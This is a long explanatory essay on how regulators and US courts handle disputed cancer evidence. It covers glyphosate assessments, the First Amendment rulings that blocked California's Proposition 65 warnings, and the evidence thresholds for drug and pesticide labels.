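Some of the findings rest on very few cases. Ten treated rats and one control rat had the most serious kind of liver cancer, but there were nine treated groups and one control group, all the same size, so the rates were almost identical. The institute's argument depends on timing. Five of the ten treated rats died before 94 weeks of age, while the control rat lived to the end of the study. That difference may be meaningful, but five deaths are little evidence. The leukaemia results are harder to dismiss, though the agencies questioned those diagnoses too, because the institute had based them only on the appearance of the cells.

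BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute, found that the study's design made it hard to compare with earlier studies and that the study did not justify a new assessment. On 8 September 2026 the EU committee decided that the study did not change its 2022 conclusion, according to Henderson (2026) in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. The committee planned to publish its reasons within a few months. After the titanium dioxide judgment, it will have to address everything relevant in the study when it gives those reasons.

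### The retracted review

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro concluded in a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The review became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate's safety. The journal retracted it in November 2025. The Art of Healing, an Australian health magazine, quotes the journal's "serious ethical concerns" about the authors' independence and Monsanto's part in developing and drafting the paper. Internal Monsanto emails released in lawsuits in 2017 had suggested that its employees wrote some of the text without credit. The journal's editor also objected that the review's conclusions about cancer relied only on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although other studies were available.

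The EPA maintains that the retraction does not affect its assessment, because it examines individual studies and does not rely directly on reviews. That is plausible for the toxicology, since nobody has retracted the experiments the review described. But trust has suffered, because readers who took the paper as independent confirmation of the manufacturer's view were reading something much closer to that view itself, and regulators still depend on company-funded experiments for much of their data.

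### The 2022 ruling and the EPA's present position

The EPA included its cancer finding in a February 2020 interim decision that allowed glyphosate to remain on sale. Environmental and farmworker groups challenged the decision, and in June 2022 the Ninth Circuit set aside the part on human health in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*.

The judges found that the EPA had contradicted itself by calling glyphosate "not likely" to cause cancer while stating that the available data did not allow it to decide whether the chemical was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Uncertainty about the main suspected cancer is a poor basis for a conclusion that sounds reassuring. The EPA's own guidelines also offer weaker descriptions, such as "suggestive evidence", which some members of the scientific panel that reviewed its work in 2016 had preferred.

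The court also found that the EPA had departed from its guidelines when it discounted animal tumours. Those guidelines treat a significant result in either a trend test or a pairwise comparison as enough to reject chance as the explanation. An assessor can still give reasons for doubting such a result, but cannot dismiss the four mice with blood vessel cancer merely because the pairwise comparison was not significant.

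The ruling removed a finding of safety but did not establish that glyphosate causes cancer. The judges faulted the reasoning and left the science to the agency, as the judges did in the EU's titanium dioxide case, although that judgment removed a finding of hazard.

The EPA withdrew the whole interim decision in September 2022 because it could not meet the court's deadline for redoing the ecological part. It said its cancer finding was not necessarily wrong and, as Genetic Literacy Project reports, promised to "revisit and better explain" it. In August 2026 the agency expected to finish a new health assessment by the end of the year. A month later it agreed to work with the Department of Health and Human Services on the evidence, and *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) gave early 2027 as the expected date. The EPA still holds that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer,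 and IARC's 2015 classification also stands.

The new assessment faces political pressure from both sides. *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut (2026)* reports that President Trump signed an order in February 2026 promoting glyphosate production as a matter of national security. His health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has campaigned against the chemical for years.

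### One set of findings, two readings

In November 2026, scientists at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of Kennedy's department, released three papers reviewing the human and animal evidence. They found a positive association between glyphosate products and cancers of the blood and lymph system. Gillam (2026), in *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*, presented this as strengthening the case against glyphosate. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, said in its press release *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) that the finding mirrored IARC's conclusion.

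In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, Health Nerd (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same papers. He quotes the statement in the review of human studies that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out" and notes that the two studies the review rated most highly found no clear link. The summary paper concludes that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and other studies did not always replicate them.

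Both readings are fair. An association that could be causal but might be due to chance is almost exactly IARC's definition of limited evidence, which its working group found in 2015, but it is also far from proof. Readers had to apply their own threshold because NIEHS did not formally grade the evidence. It had originally planned to, but its *Protocol Development* explains that the team dropped that step when it decided to write for journals.

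Even someone who accepts IARC's finding completely can reach different answers about a warning. In 2004 Acquavella and colleagues published a Monsanto-funded study that measured glyphosate in the urine of 48 farmers who had just sprayed it. The highest dose that any of them absorbed was about 0.004 milligrams per kilogram. OEHHA's estimate of glyphosate's potency in humans, 0.00062, assumes that it does cause cancer. A farmer who absorbed that highest dose every day for life would have an extra cancer risk of:

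**0.00062 × 0.004 ≈ 0.0000025, or one in 400,000**

That is a quarter of the risk California exempts from warnings. This farmer would get a warning under a threshold based on evidence of causation but not under one based on expected harm, and neither result involves misreading a study.

But the calculation relies on four mice. If glyphosate caused the 41 percent increase among heavy users, the risk would be more than 3,000 times higher than the mouse-based estimate. The two estimates are too far apart for both to be right about the same chemical. Either something other than glyphosate explains most of the lymphomas, or people are far more sensitive to it than mice, or another ingredient in the products causes the harm. Regulators applying a law based on expected harm would have to choose between the estimates before deciding what to tell the farmer, and that choice depends on the same disputed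 question of causation.

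## How US free speech law limits warnings about disputed hazards

California required a cancer warning for glyphosate because IARC had called it a probable carcinogen, but federal courts blocked the warning without ruling on whether glyphosate causes cancer. They held that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, also protects businesses from having to tell customers something that most authorities dispute. A state that wants to require a warning about a disputed hazard therefore has to meet a threshold of expert agreement, even if its own law doesn't set one.

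### Two tests for compelled warnings

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Commercial speech gets less protection than other speech, but a government must still justify requiring businesses to give customers a message.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would pay no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require lawyers to disclose those possible costs. Under this test, a government can compel a "purely factual and uncontroversial" statement if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio's requirement was meant to prevent deception, but the Ninth Circuit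 also applies the test to public health warnings, over the objections of some of its judges.

Compelled commercial statements that fall outside the Zauderer test face intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), a ruling on acrylamide by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, adds that the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would materially reduce it. This is difficult while scientists still disagree about whether the harm exists, so a state's warning about a disputed hazard is much more likely to survive if the Zauderer test applies.

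The word "uncontroversial" became much more important after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics to tell women that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, including abortion, and to give them a phone number. Some of the clinics were crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. The notice was true, but the Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

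That left it unclear whether "uncontroversial" describes the topic or the statement. For example, a label saying that a vaccine contains egg protein is an undisputed statement about a disputed topic. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that a factual statement does not become controversial merely because it can be tied to a controversial issue. In the court's view, the notice in *NIFLA* failed because it made clinics deliver a message fundamentally at odds with their mission.

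### Two notices about cell phones

The 2019 case was about radio-frequency radiation from cell phones. Berkeley required shops to give customers a notice saying that phones must meet federal exposure guidelines, that someone who carries a connected phone in a pocket or bra may exceed them, and that the manual has advice on safe use. Federal regulators already required manufacturers to put similar information in their manuals. The Ninth Circuit reviewed the notice sentence by sentence, found each sentence accurate and refused to block the notice.

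San Francisco had tried a more alarming warning a few years earlier. Its factsheet stated that research on health effects was continuing and that the World Health Organization had classified radio-frequency energy as a "possible carcinogen". A district court blocked the factsheet in 2011. The court accepted that the text was mostly true but thought it gave the impression that phones are dangerous and have escaped regulation. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2012, in a short decision that does not bind later courts.

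The main difference is that San Francisco's factsheet mentioned cancer, while Berkeley's notice did not mention any illness. Berkeley's notice survived, although it told customers only that they might exceed a guideline, not what could happen if they did. San Francisco's factsheet did not survive, even though its wording was cautious, much like the EU's "suspected of causing cancer".

Judge Michelle Friedland dissented from the part of the Berkeley ruling that upheld the notice. She thought her colleagues had checked each sentence separately and missed the overall message that carrying a phone is unsafe. She also warned that too many labels about minor risks would lead people to disbelieve labels in general. Four years later, the Ninth Circuit adopted her approach of reading a warning as a whole.

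### Five versions of the glyphosate warning

Monsanto and a coalition of farming groups sued California's Attorney General in November 2017, four months after the state listed glyphosate. They argued that they had to either disparage their own products or omit the warning and risk expensive lawsuits. Over the next five years, the state defended five versions of the warning.

The standard warning said that glyphosate was "known to the State of California to cause cancer". In February 2018, district judge William Shubb accepted that this was literally true under California's legal definition of "known". But he found it misleading because ordinary shoppers, who have not read the statute, would think the science was settled, and he temporarily blocked the requirement.

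The Attorney General then offered to replace "known" with wording that described glyphosate as listed "as causing cancer" under California law. Shubb found that this conveyed essentially the same message. The proposed text also directed readers to a state website with more information, but he held that information printed elsewhere cannot cure a misleading label.

The next version cited the two main agencies in the dispute, saying that IARC had found a cancer hazard and that the EPA had "tentatively concluded in a draft document" that there was none. Shubb objected that readers would think the authorities were evenly divided, or even leaned towards cancer, since the text made the EPA sound unsure. The Attorney General had also weakened his case at an earlier hearing by refusing the judge's suggestion to add context because it would "dilute" the warning.

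A longer version was the most informative about the evidence. It reported IARC's findings of sufficient evidence in animals and limited evidence in humans, and it gave the EPA's opposing conclusion without the word "tentatively". But it restored the statement that California had determined glyphosate was "known" to cause cancer. Shubb rejected this version and made his order permanent in June 2020. The Ninth Circuit agreed on appeal, reasoning that even if every sentence was true, the text elevated one side of "a legitimately unresolved scientific debate".

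While that appeal was pending, OEHHA wrote the glyphosate-specific warning that it adopted in 2022. The agency dropped the word "known", included the conclusions of the EPA and "other authorities" alongside IARC's, and added that many factors affect "your potential risk".

In November 2023 two of the three judges on the appeal panel rejected this version as well. They found the reference to "other authorities" ambiguous and thought readers would still believe the science was balanced, although almost every regulator disagreed with IARC. They also objected to the word "risk", because IARC had found only a hazard and no agency had concluded that glyphosate poses a cancer risk at real-world exposure levels.

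The objection to the word "risk" is only partly right. A sentence about what affects "your potential risk" does imply that there is one, but IARC never assesses risk, so the fact that it has not found one is no evidence either way. Proposition 65 also links hazard and risk, since it takes chemicals from lists of hazards and then exempts exposures too small to matter. A warning that mentioned only the hazard would not tell shoppers what the law is meant to tell them.

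OEHHA could easily have corrected the word "risk" or named more of the regulators who disagreed with IARC. The majority refused to send the text back to the district court because it thought new wording could not change the fact that there was a deep scientific debate. On that reasoning, even a perfectly balanced account of the dispute would have failed.

This strictness is defensible because people read labels quickly, and someone who sees "cancer" under the heading "WARNING" may not reach the sentence about the EPA. But the majority cited no evidence about what readers of OEHHA's text would conclude, and called the potential for deception self-evident, as the Supreme Court had in *Zauderer*. An inexpensive survey could have tested this by asking people who had read the label whether scientists agree about glyphosate.

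The majority refused to apply the Zauderer test and applied intermediate scrutiny instead, which all five versions of the warning failed. It held that a warning about a risk no regulator had confirmed, or a hazard "known" only to a small part of the scientific community, did not directly advance public health. It also reasoned that California could publish its views on a website or run an advertising campaign without forcing businesses to deliver the message.

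The argument that a state could publicize the hazard itself would defeat almost any warning label, since a state can always put up a website. But a website reaches far fewer of the people about to use the product. Labels for well-established dangers survive legal challenges only because they pass the Zauderer test, which requires a disclosure to be "uncontroversial," and so avoid intermediate scrutiny. In practice, the outcome depends on how the court interprets that word.

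### Two meanings of "controversial"

The majority used "controversial" in two senses. The warning was objectively controversial because scientific authorities disagreed about glyphosate, with IARC "essentially alone" in its view, and subjectively controversial because the businesses rejected the message and did not want to deliver it.

Judge Mary Schroeder, who dissented, pointed out that the subjective sense of "controversial" covers every product warning, because a warning always conflicts with a manufacturer's wish to sell more. If a company's disagreement were enough, a cigarette maker could defeat the warning on its packets by insisting that smoking is harmless. The majority replied in a footnote that disagreement alone was not enough. It considered the warning controversial because the businesses disagreed with it and most authorities currently supported them.

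Given that reply, the outcome depends on the state of the science and very little on the speaker's own disagreement, since any company that sues over a warning can say that it disagrees. This makes the rule less extreme than it first appears, but judges have to work out where scientific opinion lies.

Schroeder would at least have sent OEHHA's text back to the district court. The text was five accurate sentences, and the majority had called it controversial because of the very disagreement it disclosed. She found *NIFLA* of little use as a guide because it concerned abortion, not consumer protection. She also thought the majority should not have relied on the EPA, because the Ninth Circuit had set aside the agency's cancer finding in 2022 as inadequately supported.

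Her point about the EPA is fair, but it would not have changed the count much because most other regulators had also rejected IARC's conclusion. She is more convincing about the warning's text. The majority's rule prohibits requiring a label that says "experts disagree about this", even if it describes the disagreement accurately and is the most honest label possible, as it is for many new hazards.

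### Acrylamide, titanium dioxide and diethanolamine

California had much more support for its warning about acrylamide. IARC calls acrylamide probably carcinogenic, the EPA calls it likely to be carcinogenic, and the US National Toxicology Program reasonably anticipates that it is. All three relied mainly on studies in which mice and rats developed tumours. But acrylamide forms in ordinary cooked foods. Fortin's commentary on the case, *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, estimates that a single French fry contains about the entire daily amount exempt from the warning requirement.

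The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued in 2019 and won a temporary injunction in 2021. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2022, and the later glyphosate decision relied heavily on that ruling. According to Courthouse News, the panel included appointees of presidents from both parties, and it noted that the FDA itself had acknowledged that "known" might mislead people.

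OEHHA then revised the warning twice. From 2023 businesses could describe acrylamide as "a probable human carcinogen", and from 2025 they could instead quote the finding of IARC, the EPA or the National Toxicology Program. The state effectively conceded that the original warning and the 2023 text were unconstitutional, but defended the 2025 text. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled against all three and made the injunction permanent.

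The court heard conflicting evidence on whether acrylamide in food raises people's risk of cancer. Loren Lipworth, an epidemiologist hired by the Chamber, reviewed 62 studies and found none showing that it does. Gina Solomon, a doctor hired by the state, replied that such studies would have to last at least 30 years and that people's diets change too much to measure exposure well. Kurt Straif, a former head of the *IARC Monographs*, saw links with some cancers, including ovarian and breast cancer. The judge acknowledged that the state's scientific evidence was stronger than it had been in 2021 but still found no consensus.

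Much of this disagreement was between bodies that had considered different questions. IARC, the EPA and the National Toxicology Program had assessed whether acrylamide was a cancer hazard. The court contrasted them with the FDA, the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society, which had discussed the risk from acrylamide in food. None of those three had ruled out a cancer hazard. The cancer institute reported "no consistent evidence" of a link in human studies and wanted better ones. In its glyphosate ruling, the Ninth Circuit overstated the position of the institute and the cancer society when it wrote that both had concluded acrylamide was not carcinogenic.

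The difference between hazard and risk still helped the businesses, because shoppers who see a cancer warning on a bag of crisps will think that eating them raises their own risk, which the agencies had not established. California argued that the label only repeated official findings about a hazard. But the state also justified the law as a way to tell people about their risk of cancer, and the judge held that it could not "have it both ways".

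California also pointed to the exemption for exposures below the no significant risk level. The federal court replied that the exemption gives businesses "no reprieve", because they still have to pay to prove their case if someone sues. Since the Chamber had filed its suit, businesses had received 686 notices of violation and faced 92 new lawsuits over acrylamide. Many fried and baked foods exceed such a low level, so those figures do not show that the exemption fails. The California appeal court in the glyphosate listing case had taken almost the opposite view, treating the exemption as the main protection against a mistaken listing.

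The Attorney General appealed in June 2025, and the two sides were scheduled to mediate on 3 February 2026, according to the National Law Review. In August 2026, Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026) still listed the acrylamide injunction among industry's victories.

A ruling on titanium dioxide followed in August 2025. Chief Judge Troy Nunley blocked new suits over the chemical in cosmetics and personal care products, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court Holds Prop 65 TiO2 Warning Violates First Amendment* (2025). California lists titanium dioxide only as airborne, breathable particles, and Nunley found no evidence that such particles in these products would raise anyone's cancer risk, much less a "sufficient scientific consensus" that they would.

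Eleven days earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had upheld the annulment of the EU's classification of titanium dioxide because the scientific committee had not considered all the relevant factors. Nunley did not have to find any mistake in IARC's work, because a US court can accept that an evaluation was competent and still block the warning if too few other authorities share its conclusion.

The most recent chemical is diethanolamine, an ingredient in some shampoos, lotions and sunscreens. California listed it in 2012 after IARC put it in Group 2B. It attracted little attention until recent years, when businesses received more than 1,000 notices of violation, according to Greenberg Glusker's *A Clean Break*. The Personal Care Products Council, a trade association, sued in March 2026, arguing that the listing rested on a single study in a cancer-prone strain of mouse and that a parallel study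 in rats had found no link.

That description comes from the industry, and no court has tested it. IARC sometimes accepts a single well-run animal study as sufficient evidence, so a listing based mainly on one mouse study would not necessarily break IARC's rules. It would still be a weak basis for telling shoppers that a chemical is "known" to cause cancer.

The Attorney General settled by agreeing to a permanent injunction against enforcing the diethanolamine warning, in light of the earlier cases and the science, but did not concede that the warning was unconstitutional. *The Personal Care Products Council v. Bonta* (2026), signed by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California on 23 June, declares that he cannot enforce the warning "based on the current state of the relevant science". He can ask the court to lift the injunction if the facts or the law change. The order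 covers only cosmetics and personal care products, and Beveridge & Diamond's *California Prop 65* notes that an agreed judgment sets no precedent.

Diethanolamine remains on California's list, and OEHHA was still working on an official exposure level for it in July. That month, PCPC and CHPA (2026), the cosmetics association and a trade group for over-the-counter medicines, questioned the basis for finishing that work. An official level would still be useful for products the injunction doesn't cover, such as household cleaners. It would also give the state an estimate of risk, which these courts have repeatedly found missing.

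### Social media and climate disclosures

The same problem arises with hazards other than chemicals. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring social media platforms to show young users notices about how social media affects their health. A challenge to Minnesota's law requiring a mental health warning on social media was pending in 2026. Neither state is in the Ninth Circuit, so that court's glyphosate ruling does not bind judges there.

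Evidence about social media is harder to interpret than a count of tumours in mice. Researchers can measure how long teenagers spend online and how unhappy they are, but unhappy teenagers may also go online more. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered similar evidence when it struck down a California law that restricted sales of violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the packaging. The Ninth Circuit cited that case in its glyphosate ruling to support the principle that a state may not regulate commercial speech on the basis of disputed evidence.

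In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that compel companies to make statements about climate change. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The court let the state demand figures for companies' own emissions and those from the energy they buy (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). It held that the rules on risk reports and on other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers, probably violate the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

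The parts that survived require a company to report quantities it can measure or calculate from its energy bills, while the parts that failed require it to estimate other businesses' emissions or describe harm that may never happen. If later courts make the same distinction, governments will find it much easier to make companies publish measurements than warnings about the future. The AI company xAI has also challenged a California disclosure law, in a case that a later section covers.

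### Manufactured doubt

A rule that protects businesses whenever scientists disagree gives them a reason to pay for disagreement. Several groups that filed briefs in the glyphosate case warned about this, as did Schroeder. She cited *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway about how a small number of scientists obscured the evidence on tobacco smoke and global warming. The majority replied in a footnote that the concern "may have some validity", but that it was not convinced anyone had artificially manufactured this controversy.

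The majority was probably right about glyphosate. Monsanto had a hidden part in the retracted safety review, but the EU's scientific committee differed from IARC mainly over how to interpret public results on tumours in mice. Scientists could honestly disagree about those results without Monsanto's influence.

But the footnote doesn't explain how to recognise manufactured doubt in future cases. The glyphosate ruling is fairly resistant to it, because the judges mostly counted regulators, and winning over a dozen governments is harder than financing a few sceptical papers. The acrylamide ruling is more vulnerable, because the court held that the opinions of the Chamber's paid experts "bolstered" the uncertainty. The court noted that one of them, the toxicologist Andrew Maier, had once directed an organisation that industry groups underwrite, and that the food industry had helped to fund his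 published work on acrylamide. It did not say how much these ties should reduce the weight of his opinion.

Both sides in American litigation normally pay experts, and California had hired its own. But California has to show that scientists broadly agree, while a business only has to show that they do not, which is much easier to do with one or two well-qualified witnesses. Courts could reduce this problem by counting only the views of bodies that have reviewed the evidence themselves and have no financial interest in the result, but none of these rulings does so.

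### How much consensus the cases require

The courts have described the necessary agreement in several ways. The Ninth Circuit wants a "strong scientific consensus" but says that "uncontroversial" does not mean "unanimous". The acrylamide ruling says that consensus need not be complete, and the titanium dioxide ruling calls for a "sufficient" one. None of them gives a number, and all four challenges to Proposition 65 warnings ended the same way:

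| Chemical | Who found a cancer hazard | Who disagreed or had doubts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate | IARC | The EPA, OEHHA and most foreign regulators | Warning blocked; upheld on appeal in 2023 |
| Acrylamide in food | IARC, the EPA and the National Toxicology Program, among others | The FDA, National Cancer Institute and American Cancer Society, about the risk from food | Warning blocked in 2025; state appealed |
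| Titanium dioxide in cosmetics | IARC, from studies of rats | The FDA permits it in cosmetics, within limits | Warning blocked in 2025 |
| Diethanolamine in cosmetics | IARC, mainly from one mouse study according to the industry | No federal or California agency had independently linked it to cancer in humans | Warning blocked by agreement in 2026 |

Acrylamide is the most informative case because the warning failed even though three major scientific bodies agreed about the hazard. Such agreement is apparently not enough if the label implies a risk that other respected bodies doubt. The cases do not show how much agreement would be enough, since no cancer warning has yet passed. Warnings about tobacco or asbestos presumably would pass, but the evidence for them is so far above the threshold that they do not help to locate it.

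An earlier example gives a rough idea of what a consensus rule costs. Take again the five imaginary bodies that each wrongly condemn 5 percent of harmless chemicals and miss 30 percent of carcinogens, with independent errors. The number of bodies that must agree has a very large effect:

| Bodies that must agree | Harmless chemicals that get a warning | Carcinogens that get no warning |
|---|---|---|
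| Any one of five | 23 percent | 0.2 percent |
| At least three | 0.1 percent | 16 percent |
| At least four | 0.003 percent | 47 percent |

Proposition 65 uses the rule in the first row, and the federal courts have moved California toward the rules further down the table, which require more bodies to agree. Requiring three bodies instead of one seems worthwhile if false alarms are common and harmful, because it eliminates nearly all of them and still catches five carcinogens in six. Requiring a fourth eliminates almost no further false alarms but misses nearly half of the carcinogens. As before, shared errors would make the actual differences smaller. But "strong consensus" could mean either three or four of these five bodies, and the choice would still greatly affect how many carcinogens are missed.

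The model also assumes that every body has examined every chemical, which is far from true. Few agencies other than IARC had evaluated diethanolamine, and the trade association used the others' silence as evidence against the warning. An agency may be silent only because it has not examined the chemical. If courts treat silence as disagreement, a newly discovered hazard cannot qualify for a warning until several agencies have found the time and money to study it, however good the first study was.

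A state can avoid some of this by requiring a statement that does not depend on the disputed science. Berkeley's notice survived because it repeated an undisputed federal guideline. By the same logic, California could probably require labels stating that a weedkiller contains glyphosate, or how much acrylamide is in a bag of crisps. Such labels would help people who already know about the dispute, but other people would not learn from them why the information might matter.

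## When new evidence obliges a company to warn: medicines, pesticides and securities

US medicines law requires warnings on much weaker evidence than the strong scientific consensus that the Ninth Circuit demanded for California's cancer warnings. Drug labels also have to change as new evidence emerges, because some side effects appear only after very large numbers of people have taken the drug. For medicines, pesticides and the bad news that companies must share with investors, the law has to specify how much new evidence is enough and who must act on it.

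### How much evidence a drug warning needs

Clinical trials are usually too small to find rare side effects. If a drug harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 users has a 74 percent chance of including no cases. Once a million people have taken the drug, it will have harmed about 100 of them, and the first evidence will often be scattered reports from doctors and patients.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the label of a prescription drug must warn of any clinically significant hazard once there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if causation has not been proved. The threshold is lower for the list of adverse reactions, which covers those for which there is "some basis to believe" that the drug is the cause. It is higher for a contraindication, which tells doctors not to use the drug in certain patients and requires a known hazard, not just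 a theoretical possibility.

FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) lists seven factors for judging whether evidence is "reasonable". They include how often people report an adverse reaction, whether it is more common on the drug than on a placebo, whether it becomes more common at higher doses, and whether it stops when a patient comes off the drug and returns when the patient starts again. The agency does not weight the factors, so two careful reviewers could disagree about the same evidence.

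A label can even warn about a reaction that no patient has had. The FDA recommends this if the drug's chemistry makes the reaction likely, or if animal studies raise substantial concern, for example about birth defects. The label should generally say that the reaction has not been observed with this drug. The agency also wants warnings to convey any uncertainty about causation and to avoid vague words such as "rare". California's standard warning does neither, though drug labels have the advantage of being read mainly by doctors, who can follow a paragraph of qualifications.

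The FDA's threshold is lower than the standard in personal injury cases, where a patient normally has to prove that the drug more likely than not caused the injury. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, a regulator can intervene before anyone is hurt, so it does not have to meet the courts' standard of causation. A company may therefore have to warn about a side effect that no patient could prove in court. For the same reason, a warning on the label is weak evidence that the drug caused a particular person's illness.

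### Adding a warning before the FDA approves it

A manufacturer that learns of a new hazard can send the FDA a "changes being effected" supplement with new label text and start using the text before the agency approves it, although the agency may later reject it. The lawyer Allison Zieve recalls in testimony for Public Citizen that the FDA generally required prior approval for all label changes until 1982. Brand-name manufacturers asked for the exception, arguing that the requirement caused costly delays and took reviewers away from more important work.

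In 2008 the FDA limited when companies can change a drug's label without its prior approval. They must have newly acquired information and sufficient evidence of a causal association. For warnings, that means "reasonable evidence", the same threshold that makes a warning compulsory. Public Citizen had objected that the two thresholds need not match, and that companies should be allowed to warn before the evidence is strong enough to require it.

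The objection has some force, because with a single threshold, a company that is unsure whether its evidence is "reasonable" cannot safely use the shortcut, and by the time it is sure, the warning is overdue. But a lower threshold for voluntary warnings would also let companies fill their labels with poorly supported warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, as firms do in California, and doctors may miss an important warning on a label that lists 40.

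The Supreme Court held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that patients can sue manufacturers for failing to strengthen a warning, because manufacturers can do so before the FDA approves the change. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her hand and forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, and some of it entered an artery. The label warned of gangrene but did not tell clinicians to use a drip, which is much safer than a direct injection. Wyeth argued for preemption, meaning that federal law overrode state law. It claimed that a state jury could not find the label inadequate because the FDA had approved it.

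The justices rejected this by six votes to three. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning itself, and there was no "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the change. Before Levine, at least 20 other patients had needed amputations after Phenergan injections. The Court also observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers had better access to information about their own products.

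In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), the US Supreme Court explained what counts as clear evidence. More than 500 people who had taken Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug, sued over unusual fractures of the thigh bone. Merck replied that the FDA had rejected a warning it proposed in 2008. But the proposed text described "stress fractures", which are usually much less serious, and the patients argued that the agency had objected only to that wording. Merck added a warning about the thigh fractures in 2011, after the FDA called for one.

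The Court held that a manufacturer escapes liability only if it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the FDA replied that it would not approve that warning. Judges, not juries, decide whether this happened. The rule is sensible because it rewards companies for sending their evidence to the regulator early and asking a clear question.

Patients who take generic drugs have much less protection. A generic drug's label must match the brand-name label, so its manufacturer cannot add a warning before the brand-name label has one. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that patients therefore cannot sue the generic manufacturer for failing to add a warning. As a result, whether a patient harmed by a drug can sue its manufacturer can depend on which version the pharmacist stocked.

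The FDA can also act first. In 2007 Congress gave it the power to order label changes, which it previously had to negotiate. Under the procedure in FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders*, the agency notifies the manufacturer of new safety information, and the manufacturer must either propose new text or explain why it thinks no change is needed.

The agency used this power in 2021 for oral blood thinners. According to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*, reports to the FDA and articles in medical journals had suggested that the drugs could cause uterine bleeding serious enough to need surgery. The FDA's Sentinel programme, which analyses insurance claims and health records, then ran a study that supported the suspicion, and the agency required a warning on the whole class. In practice, "reasonable evidence" can therefore mean much more than a collection of reports, at least when the regulator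 can run a study.

### Why Roundup users can no longer sue over the label

Pesticide makers generally cannot add a safety warning until the EPA approves it. Federal law requires a warning if it is necessary to protect people from risk that is unreasonable given the costs and benefits of using the pesticide. This threshold depends mainly on expected harm, and the statute sets no standard for how strong the evidence of that harm must be.

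In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether a state jury can reach a different conclusion from the EPA. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Court reversed that result 7–2 on 25 June.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion starts from a clause that bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Both sides accepted that a duty enforced through a lawsuit counts as a state requirement. Before the EPA approves a pesticide, it must determine that the label contains every necessary warning, and the manufacturer must then use that label until the agency approves or requires a change. The majority concluded that the approved label is itself a federal requirement and that a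 cancer warning would add to it. The Court reasoned the same way about medical devices in 2008. Kavanaugh also objected to punishing a company retroactively for using the label the government had told it to use.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had relied on the wrong federal requirement. The statute prohibits the sale of "misbranded" pesticides, including any that lack a necessary warning, and in her view Missouri law imposed the same requirement. The statute also treats EPA registration as initial evidence that a product complies, which others can rebut, and not as a defence to a charge of misbranding. Jackson concluded that the EPA's approval could not settle whether a warning was missing.

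Jackson's best example also involved Monsanto. In 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn users that the product could leak onto them. The agency soon decided that the label was inadequate and penalised Monsanto for selling a misbranded product. She also found at least six occasions when the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval. One of the manufacturers was a subsidiary of Bayer, which has owned Monsanto since 2018.

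The majority answered that the provision about registration applies only to federal enforcement and is left over from 1947, when registration was almost automatic. It relied on the government's assurance that the EPA does not pursue companies for using an approved label, which is hard to reconcile with the 1999 case. Still, the majority fairly argues that a manufacturer could face different demands in different states if any jury could find an approved label inadequate. Congress had tried to prevent such differences.

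Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the ruling as covering warnings that the EPA judged unnecessary after assessing the data. On that reading, a suit over a hazard the agency never examined might survive. Another firm, Dechert (2026), expects the reasoning to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, because similar clauses cover them.

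### When the regulator is slow

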